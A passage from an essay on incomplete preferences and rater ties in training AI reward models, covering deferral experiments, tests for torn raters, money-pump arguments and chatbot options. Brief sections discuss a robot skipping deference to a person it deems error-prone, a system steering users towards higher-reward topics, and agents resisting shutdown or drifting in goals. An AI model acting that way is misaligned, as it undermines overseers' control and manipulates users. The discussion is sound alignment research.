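People's choices also became more consistent with practice. In the first round, 34% of people made choices that fitted a strict ranking, and by the fifth 57.5% did, although they received no feedback. A reversal between an early round and a late one may therefore mean that the person has worked out what they prefer.

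Deferral hardly changed across the five rounds, with 15% or 16% of people deferring at least once in each round and 7% deferring on at least one set in all five. Dohmen and Gerasimou think this may support what Amartya Sen called assertive incompleteness, in which a person holds that two options can't be ranked. Sen contrasted it with tentative incompleteness, which more thought or information could resolve.

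The results for individual sets suggest another explanation. One set of two lotteries accounted for 192 of the 486 deferrals. The researchers made it by halving every chance of winning in another set, which drew only 59 deferrals. The halving kept the trade-off between the lotteries the same, so it added no conflict, but it made the probabilities awkward numbers such as 17.5% and cut the average prize from 12 to 6. Of the 22 people who deferred all five times on some set, 20 did so on this one. They may simply have wanted to avoid hard arithmetic for a small prize, as Dohmen and Gerasimou acknowledge. Raters who decline to compare two long technical answers may have a similar reason.

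### Measuring a range of indecision

A series of small improvements can show how far indecision extends, while a single improvement gives only a yes or a no. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe a design by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer in which people compare a fixed lottery with a sure sum that rises in small steps, and say at each step whether they are sure of their preference. Someone who thinks the lottery exactly as good as £10 should be unsure at £10 and sure at the next step. Someone who is unsure from £8 to £13 either can't rank the options or can't tell which is better. But people's rewards depend only on the step at which they say they would switch, so they have no financial reason to report the range accurately. In *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered a plan for a similar study in which people can defer at some steps.

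Another approach lets people leave the decision to a random device, as with the coin in the kidney studies. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let people choose a gamble with known odds, one with unknown odds, or a random choice between the two. About half the participants left the decision to chance more than once. Complete preferences can't explain that pattern for the questions they faced. In a follow-up, about half of these people would never pay a small amount for the random choice, and about a third always would. Those who paid apparently valued the randomness itself. Charging a small amount for the coin flip could also help separate kidney participants who thought a lottery was fair from those who couldn't decide.

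For a more recent experiment, reported in *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a method that rewards honest answers and identifies choices that broad classes of complete preferences can't explain. They attribute deliberate randomisation to a mix of indifference, hedging (spreading the risk over both options) and incomplete preferences.

### Tests for raters

The participants in all these experiments could receive what they chose, but raters don't. If a developer charged raters a fee for declining, a torn rater could avoid it by picking at random and would lose nothing, because someone else gets the answer. Tests for raters therefore have to change the answers or the questions rather than the payment. In the ideal case, five tests would give these results:

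| Test | Indifferent rater | Torn rater |
|---|---|---|
| Improve one answer slightly | Picks the improved answer | Still can't choose |
| Repeat the same pair | May switch | May switch |
| Offer "equal" and "torn" buttons | Presses "equal" | Presses "torn" |
| Ask for reasons | Has little to say for either answer | Has strong reasons for both |
| Time the response | Answers quickly | Takes longer |

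**Slight improvements.** This test doesn't rely on raters to describe their own state of mind. A developer could show the original manuscript pair to 100 raters, and show another 100 a version in which the blunt answer has an extra friendly sentence. If 60 of the first group mark a tie but only 10 of the second do, most of the original ties came from indifference. If 55 of the second group mark a tie, indifference probably doesn't explain most of the original ties. Each rater sees only one version, so nobody can spot the edit and pick the longer answer because someone has worked on it.

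The test can still indicate conflict when raters didn't notice the difference or lacked facts. It can also miss a real conflict if the edit is large enough to settle it, so using several sizes of improvement is better than using one, as in the lists of rising sums. The result describes the group and doesn't show which individual raters were torn.

**Repeats.** Indifferent and torn raters can both switch answers when asked the same question twice, so a developer who counts every switch as conflict will mistake synonym pairs for dilemmas. Torn raters who remember their first answer can repeat it, which hides the conflict. A long gap between the two questions reduces this problem but gives raters more time to form a view. If they resolve the conflict and change their answer, the switch would look like a careless mistake.

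**Separate buttons.** Separate buttons for "torn" and "indifferent" are easy to add to every comparison, but when few ties come from conflict, even a low error rate can make many of the "torn" reports false. Suppose 10 of 120 ties come from torn raters and 110 from indifferent ones. If 80% of the torn raters and 10% of the indifferent ones press "torn", 8 of those reports will be correct and 11 will be false. If only 2% of the indifferent raters press it by mistake, about four reports in five will be correct.

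Clearer button labels would help raters avoid confusing a tie with a conflict. "Equally good, and a small improvement to either would decide it" is harder than "tie" to confuse with "strong reasons on both sides". A developer could also estimate how often raters make this mistake by mixing in pairs like "begin" and "start", for which "torn" is almost certainly wrong. A third button for missing information would keep raters who don't know enough to judge from choosing either of the other two. No button should involve less work than the others, because tired raters will use it to move on.

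After calling two answers tied, a rater could score the strongest reason for each from 0 to 10. Scores of 8 and 8 suggest conflict, while 1 and 1 suggest indifference. This test comes closest to measuring the total evidence in Flanigan and Si's model. Raters should give these scores after choosing, because the students in Dhar's study deferred their choice more often when they rated the features first.

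Raters may still invent reasons to justify a tie they marked without much thought, which would make indifference look like conflict. People also use scales differently, so a rater who never scores above 5 would never appear torn. A developer could correct for this by comparing each score with the same rater's scores on other pairs.

Response time is the least reliable of the five signals. In Gerasimou's experiment, people took 6.2 seconds on average to defer a choice between two bundles and 6.0 seconds to choose one, so a developer couldn't have picked out the deferrals by their speed. The slowest response was choosing both, which took an extra click. Practice had a much larger effect in the lottery experiment, where the median response time fell from 16.2 seconds in the first round to 6.3 in the last. A slow response may come from a new rater or a long answer, and a rater who has seen many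 conflicts between honesty and kindness may recognise another at once. Response times are more useful for finding raters who answered too quickly to have read both answers.

Each of these tests can fail for a different reason, so a developer would learn more from two or three tests that agree than from one test run on a larger sample. The buttons could go on every comparison. The edited versions and the questions about reasons take more work, so they could be limited to a sample of the pairs that raters called equal or said they were torn over. The sample should also include some pairs with a recorded preference, because many of the gift-card deferrals seem to have turned into preferences when people couldn't defer.

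## Whether alignment should preserve conflict or average it away

Suppose a developer runs several of these tests and finds that most of the raters who tied the two answers about the manuscript were torn. The developer could still train on the ties as if the answers were equally good. The argument against doing so has three premises:

1. Some ties report strong reasons on both sides that more information would not settle.
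2. A model that learns "equal" from such a tie acts differently from a model that learns "torn".
3. The behaviour that comes from learning "equal" is worse by the rater's own standards.

If all three are true, developers should keep these conflicts in some form rather than average them into a score.

### How style can decide between honesty and kindness

The earlier example illustrates the claim about behaviour. The blunt answer scored 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and the kind answer scored 2 and 8. A reward model that has learned to weigh the two values equally gives both answers a 5. Suppose the kind answer also reads a little more smoothly, and the reward model adds 0.2 for that. With τ at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of the kind answer by about 7.4. If the reference model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the kind one 88% of the time.

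So a small difference in style determines whether the author hears about the faults. If kind answers are usually smoother, perhaps because a list of faults is hard to write gracefully, the model's answers to most authors will leave out the faults, even though no rater judged kindness more important than honesty.

Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* sketches an alternative that uses several reward models with slightly different weights. It applies the earlier rule that an answer must win at every weight in a range. Wang takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each have a different but permissible ranking. The table applies three weights to the manuscript pair and the synonym pair, with a style bonus of 0.2 in each.

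| Weight on honesty | Kind answer's lead over the blunt one | Smoother synonym answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 60% | −1.0 | 0.2 |

A single reward model with equal weights uses only the middle row, where the two pairs look the same. When all three rows are used, the smoother synonym answer wins in all of them, as it should, but the style bonus doesn't decide the manuscript pair. The kind answer would need a style advantage of more than 1.2 points to win at every weight.

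Wang proposes this but hasn't built it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than one reward model. Somebody also has to choose the range of weights. With a range from 45% to 55%, a style advantage of just over 0.6 would be enough. Reward models can also differ because they had too little data, not because of conflict. Wang makes a similar point about using a model's own uncertainty to find hard choices, since near-even probabilities can also come from ignorance or from equality between the options.

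Critics can reply that the model has to answer anyway. Spizzirri thinks no correct weights exist, but still argues that keeping values separate only postpones the decision. When the system acts, it needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human judgement, and human judgement doesn't scale to every decision.

Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that having to choose between two options doesn't make an agent indifferent between them, since it may pick arbitrarily. This is a good point about the agent's preferences, but if a chatbot can send only the blunt answer or the kind one, its user can't tell from one reply whether the model learned to rate the two as equal or to represent a conflict between them.

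The difference shows once the model has other options, such as a third answer that asks the author what kind of feedback they want. An ordinary reward model can learn to favour this answer too. If raters who can't choose between the first two answers prefer the third to both, the Bradley–Terry formula will give it the highest score. A chatbot can therefore behave as if it were torn without having incomplete preferences. The developer still has to know which prompts call for such an answer, and a record that raters were torn helps identify them, while a record of "equal" gives no reason to write a third answer.

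A single score also rewards a reply that does well on both values. The gentle but complete version of the blunt answer, rated 8 for honesty and 5 for kindness, scores 6.5 under equal weights and beats both originals. The argument for preserving conflict therefore applies to prompts where no such reply exists, which are probably less common than tied pairs.

### Whether reflection would settle the conflict

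Many ties come from haste, avoidance or views that the rater hasn't formed yet. The evidence on ratings supports this objection to preserving conflict for most ties, since draws in Chatbot Arena were more common on easy questions. The argument for preservation holds if even some ties reflect a lasting conflict, but there is little evidence that they do. The best evidence comes from people who kept deferring on the same lotteries over five rounds, and many of them may just have disliked the arithmetic.

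Wang also doubts that developers could collect these ties at scale. Incommensurability isn't an everyday concept, so a button for it would work only if raters could tell it apart from uncertainty and indifference. Trained experts might be able to make that distinction, but a small panel of experts wouldn't represent the public. The slight-improvement test avoids part of this problem.

Even a real conflict might not last. Wang and Chang both think that people can resolve a hard choice by deliberating, without learning any new facts. Wang's example is Sartre's student, who has to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. On this view, if he decides to fight, he has changed what he prefers, and to some extent who he is, rather than discovered that fighting was better all along.

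If that is right, waiting for raters to decide won't reveal a shared answer. One rater may commit to honesty and another, after equally careful thought, to kindness. Either commitment would be the rater's, not the manuscript author's. But some raters with unformed views may realise on reflection that they care more about honesty in such cases, and their second answer is better data than their first.

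A developer could find out which is more common by asking torn raters again a few days later. If nearly all of those who have since decided choose the blunt answer, the ties hid a shared preference and the model should learn it. If they split evenly, more reflection is unlikely to help.

### Whether the rater has anything to complain about

It is hard to argue that the outcome is worse by the rater's own standards, because if neither answer is better, a model that sends the kind one hasn't sent the worse one. Any objection has to be about how the model chose, or about the effect of choosing the same way many times.

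Ruth Chang objects to how machines choose between options that are on a par. In an interview with Oxford's student newspaper (*Ruth Chang*, Cherwell, 2026), she argues that ranking such options distorts their value, and that acting on the distortion at scale becomes misalignment. In *Human in the Loop!*, she allows a machine to flip a coin when it faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but she thinks nothing about how options on a par compare can justify a coin flip.

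Here, smoother prose is about as good a reason to choose an answer as a coin flip. Chang's argument against letting style decide therefore works only if the two answers are on a par. If they are incomparable, as Raz would probably hold, Chang's own view permits an arbitrary choice. The case for parity is weaker than the case for incomparability, so the objection to letting style decide needs more support.

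In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue, without relying on parity, that an AI system with a complete ranking might reliably promote some outcomes over others before people have formed any preference between them. They give the example of a system that steers people into particular careers, or a society towards a particular structure, because its ranking puts those first. A rater who is torn over which reply one author should get may still object to a system that gives millions of authors the kind reply because it reads better. Developers can describe this pattern to raters and ask whether they accept it.

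Wang also makes an argument about trust. If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, people would think something was wrong with him, and they may feel the same about an AI agent that never finds a choice hard. Wang concedes that people have relied for decades on software that can't recognise hard choices. The argument is stronger for agents that do many kinds of work with little supervision.

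Averaging conflict away may also weaken human oversight. Benavoli and colleagues study a theoretical game in which a robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a person who may stop it. A robot that is too sure of what the person wants, and considers the person irrational, has less reason to defer. In a simplified version, the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +1 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −1.

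| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.2 |
| Defers to a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 |
| Defers to a person who judges correctly half the time | 0.1 |

A torn person who is forced to choose may pick differently on different days, and so can look to the robot like the person in the last row. In this example, a robot that treated the reversals as errors would act without asking. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems need to allow for incomplete preferences and represent their own uncertainty about what people want. The danger depends on the robot inferring from reversals on hard comparisons that the person would also make errors in judging its plans. A better learner might avoid that inference.

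Averaging the weights produces a compromise only if raters score middling answers higher than both extremes, so defenders of averaging can't assume that it is a fair compromise. With equal weights, a middling answer that scores 5 for honesty and 5 for kindness gets a weighted total of 5, the same as the blunt answer and the kind one. In that case, averaging doesn't favor the middling answer over either extreme.

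A better objection is that raters may overuse any label that lets them avoid a difficult judgement. With averaging, ties chosen out of laziness only make the scores less precise. But if the developer uses "torn" labels to teach a chatbot when to ask questions, raters who choose them out of laziness will produce a chatbot that asks when the answer is obvious. Control pairs and buttons that all take equal effort can limit the problem, but preserving conflict is still more sensitive to careless raters than averaging is.

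### Trading your way to a loss

The best-known argument for complete preferences is that somebody may be able to lead an agent with gaps in its preferences through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Suppose an AI agent has drafted a blunt answer, A, and can't rank it against a kind one, B. A− is a slightly harsher version of A, with a kindness score of 1.5 instead of 2. The agent prefers A to A−, but it can't rank A− against B either. Someone offers to swap A for B. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. They then offer to swap B for A−, and it may accept again for the same reason. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with A−, although it could have kept A.

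With the range of weights from 40% to 60%, the blunt answer's kindness can keep falling. Three more rounds of the same kind would bring it down to 0 without the agent ever accepting a draft that it ranked below the one it held.

Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

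The policy also works for longer series of choices, as long as the agent knows what offers are coming and looks ahead. The agent won't enter a stage where every outcome is worse than something it could have had, so it always has an acceptable option left. It also never has to pass over a better option for a worse one, because any option worse than a forbidden one would also be worse than what the agent had turned down, and the policy would forbid it too.

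Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, rejects the policy because A is gone by the time the agent chooses between B and A−, so its earlier availability is a sunk cost. In his view, the mistake was the first swap, which could lead to nothing better than A and might lead to something worse. A cautious agent would have kept A. Gustafsson then designs a longer series of offers that also exploits cautious agents. The series includes A−−, which is worse than A−, and B−, which is worse than B.

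| Step | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A− | It goes to step 2 |
| 2 | It gets A−− | It goes to step 3 |
| 3 | It gets B | It goes to step 4 |
| 4 | It gets B− | It keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards. At step 4 it can't rank B− against A, so it might take B−. At step 3 it would therefore take B rather than risk ending up with B−. That makes step 2 a choice between A−− and B, which it can't rank, so it might take A−−. At step 1 it therefore accepts A− to avoid that risk. It ends up with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing everything.

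Thornley's policy also blocks this series, because an agent that has refused B won't accept B−, and one that has refused A− won't accept A−−. Refusing at step 1 can then lead only to A or B, so the agent has no reason to settle for A−. The dispute is over whether an agent may take its past refusals into account. In an online reply to Thornley, Gustafsson repeats that the agent has no reason at the second choice to rule out A−.

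Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires of people, but a developer doesn't have to settle that question, because they can build an agent that records what it has refused and follows the policy. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh has no such record, but it also rarely faces a series of linked trades. Agents that work for days on one task are most at risk, and they can keep a record.

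Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the policy into a formal rule. It extends a rule from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, which also holds that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Petersen's agent chooses between whole plans and discards any plan that is worse than another available one. Petersen proves that the agent never follows a dominated plan, even under uncertainty. Petersen also shows that the constraints from past choices don't eventually make the agent act as if it had a complete ranking. Some gaps remain however many choices it makes, even when it doesn't foresee its later options.

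Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can commit itself to more complete ones and do better even by its original standards. Their starting point is an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. Such an agent does miss gains, because if it could swap A for B and then B for an improved A+, it would refuse the first swap and keep A. Under Petersen's rule, an agent that knew about both offers would end up with B or A+. The loss therefore comes from failing to plan, which an agent can fix without completing its preferences.

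Gustafsson also answers the objection that completeness requires an opinion about everything. Just as a calculator needs a method for working out sums rather than a store of every answer, a person needs only a method for ranking options when they compare them. A reward model easily meets this requirement, since it can score any answer. But even a successful money pump would show only that an agent needs some complete ranking. If honesty and kindness were unranked, it would give no reason to treat them as equal, or to let the developer rank them rather than the user.

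Thornley proposes using gaps in an AI agent's preferences for another purpose, to build agents that don't resist shutdown. A developer could design such gaps even if no human rater had ever been torn between options, so the proposal doesn't directly support preserving raters' ties.

### Keeping the reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact, but treat them as approximations. They propose a three-stage model of human decisions, in which people evaluate the options separately on each value, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide. The second stage may leave some pairs of options unranked.

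A good argument for averaging is that within one context, such as a particular role or task, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, even if they wouldn't accept the same trade-offs throughout their lives. A developer might therefore weight those values one way for feedback on manuscripts and another way for medical questions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this isn't enough for a system that adds up its rewards across contexts. If recipes typically earn it 8 points and manuscripts 5, it can raise its total by steering the author towards asking for recipes. A model rewarded only for single replies has little incentive to do this, but one trained to maximise reward over a long relationship with a user might have more.

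In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object to preference data more broadly, because a person who puts career before relationships produces the same data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They want "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from passing wants and record why someone holds those values. They also note that a researcher who asks about truth-telling and kindness to learn whether someone values integrity must already understand what integrity is. They say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

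Recording reasons and leaving preferences incomplete are separate proposals. A rater who firmly prefers the blunt answer has reasons worth recording, and a torn rater's reasons might reveal a fact that would settle the choice. Flanigan and Si suggest a method that could serve both purposes, in which people first state their priorities directly and the learner uses those priorities to interpret their comparisons. In their simulations, letting people report indecision also considerably reduced the number of questions the learner needed.

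Work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI that serves people with different values, mostly addresses disagreement between people. A model might present a range of reasonable views or adopt the viewpoint a user asks for. Wang argues that conflict could remain even without disagreement, because every expert might agree that no precise weights are correct.

### What a chatbot could do with the conflict

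The simplest option is for the chatbot to state the trade-off in a sentence or two. It could tell the author that detailed criticism might be upsetting the night before a deadline, but that encouragement alone might leave problems unfixed. This also reveals that the manuscript has problems, so it is much less kind than encouragement alone.

A model trained to name trade-offs can also become evasive. Suppose raters like balanced replies and the reward model learns to add 0.3 to their score. With τ at 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of a balanced reply by about 20 wherever the bonus applies. A user who asks whether a medicine is dangerous with alcohol might then read that there are considerations on both sides. To prevent this, developers need comparisons in which a balanced reply is clearly worse.

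Asking users which kind of feedback they want leaves the decision to the people with the most at stake, who also know whether they have time to revise. The chatbot should ask everyone who submits a manuscript, because if it asked only users with weak manuscripts, they could infer the verdict from the question. But answering takes some effort. Suppose that getting an unwanted kind of feedback does a user 1 unit of harm and having to answer a question does 0.2. If users are evenly divided, always sending the same kind of feedback does 0.5 units of harm on average, so asking is better. If 90% want blunt feedback, always sending it does only 0.1 on average, so asking is worse. The choice therefore depends on how users divide, and a rater's being torn is only indirect evidence of that.

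If the author is also torn, asking them leaves them with the hard choice. Chang would accept this. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can then commit to one option. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project she leads to redesign how AI systems handle value-laden decisions, supported by public funding for AI safety research.

Offering both answers works for a holiday plan, because the user can read two itineraries and pick one. It doesn't work for feedback on a manuscript, because an author who sees the list of faults can't benefit from a reply that leaves them out. Offering both also makes replies longer, and an agent that has to book a flight or send an email usually can't act on two different answers.

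A chatbot could also choose at random. Wang says this is fast, takes few resources and may be fairer, and considers it entirely appropriate for a light choice such as Lisbon or Barcelona. Unlike the style bonus, choosing with even odds doesn't favour one value across millions of conversations. But giving two replies equal scores doesn't produce even odds, because it leaves the reference model's odds in place. Authors with equally weak manuscripts would also get different treatment for no reason, and anyone who disliked the blunt reply could ask again until the kind one appeared. Wang adds that randomising weakens the link between an agent and its decision, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

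Handing the choice to a person other than the user works best when choices are rare and slow. A self-driving car that returned control to the driver at every hard choice would be pointless and dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether to delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the stakes. For a chatbot the stakes surely matter as well, because reviewing a choice of adjective takes about as much effort as reviewing a choice of medical advice.

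Wang also considers letting the AI resolve the conflict by revising its own objectives, as people do. No current system can do this the way people can, and Wang sees risks in building one that could. Its goals might drift away from human ones and become harder to interpret, and people may want to make some value trade-offs themselves. In the manuscript example, the chatbot can ask the author, so there is no need to take that risk.

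### When averaging is the better policy

Averaging is better for the many comparisons where little is at stake, such as whether a recipe should be slightly clearer or slightly more cheerful. A user who gets the version they like less loses almost nothing, and would find a question about it more annoying than the mistake. Averaging is also better when the system has to act within seconds, or when the developer has too few ratings to tell conflict from carelessness. If each pair has only four raters, two "torn" labels are a weak basis for changing a chatbot's behavior.

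A single set of weights can also be right when one rule has to cover everyone. Wang describes work by Bertsimas and colleagues on how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients across the country a fairer chance, but longer journeys can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules, showed how each would affect deaths, regional fairness and transport, and left the choice to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a rule, it gives every patient a definite rank.

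In that arrangement, people face the conflict once, publicly, and the software then applies fixed weights. A developer could do the same for feedback on manuscripts by publishing the weight it gives to honesty and letting users change it. This is still averaging, but the weights come from a decision that people can see and dispute, unlike the weights a reward model learns from ties.

Developers should settle some conflicts in advance without averaging them. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the task. An agent torn between finishing its work and obeying that instruction would be unsafe, even if some raters found the choice hard.
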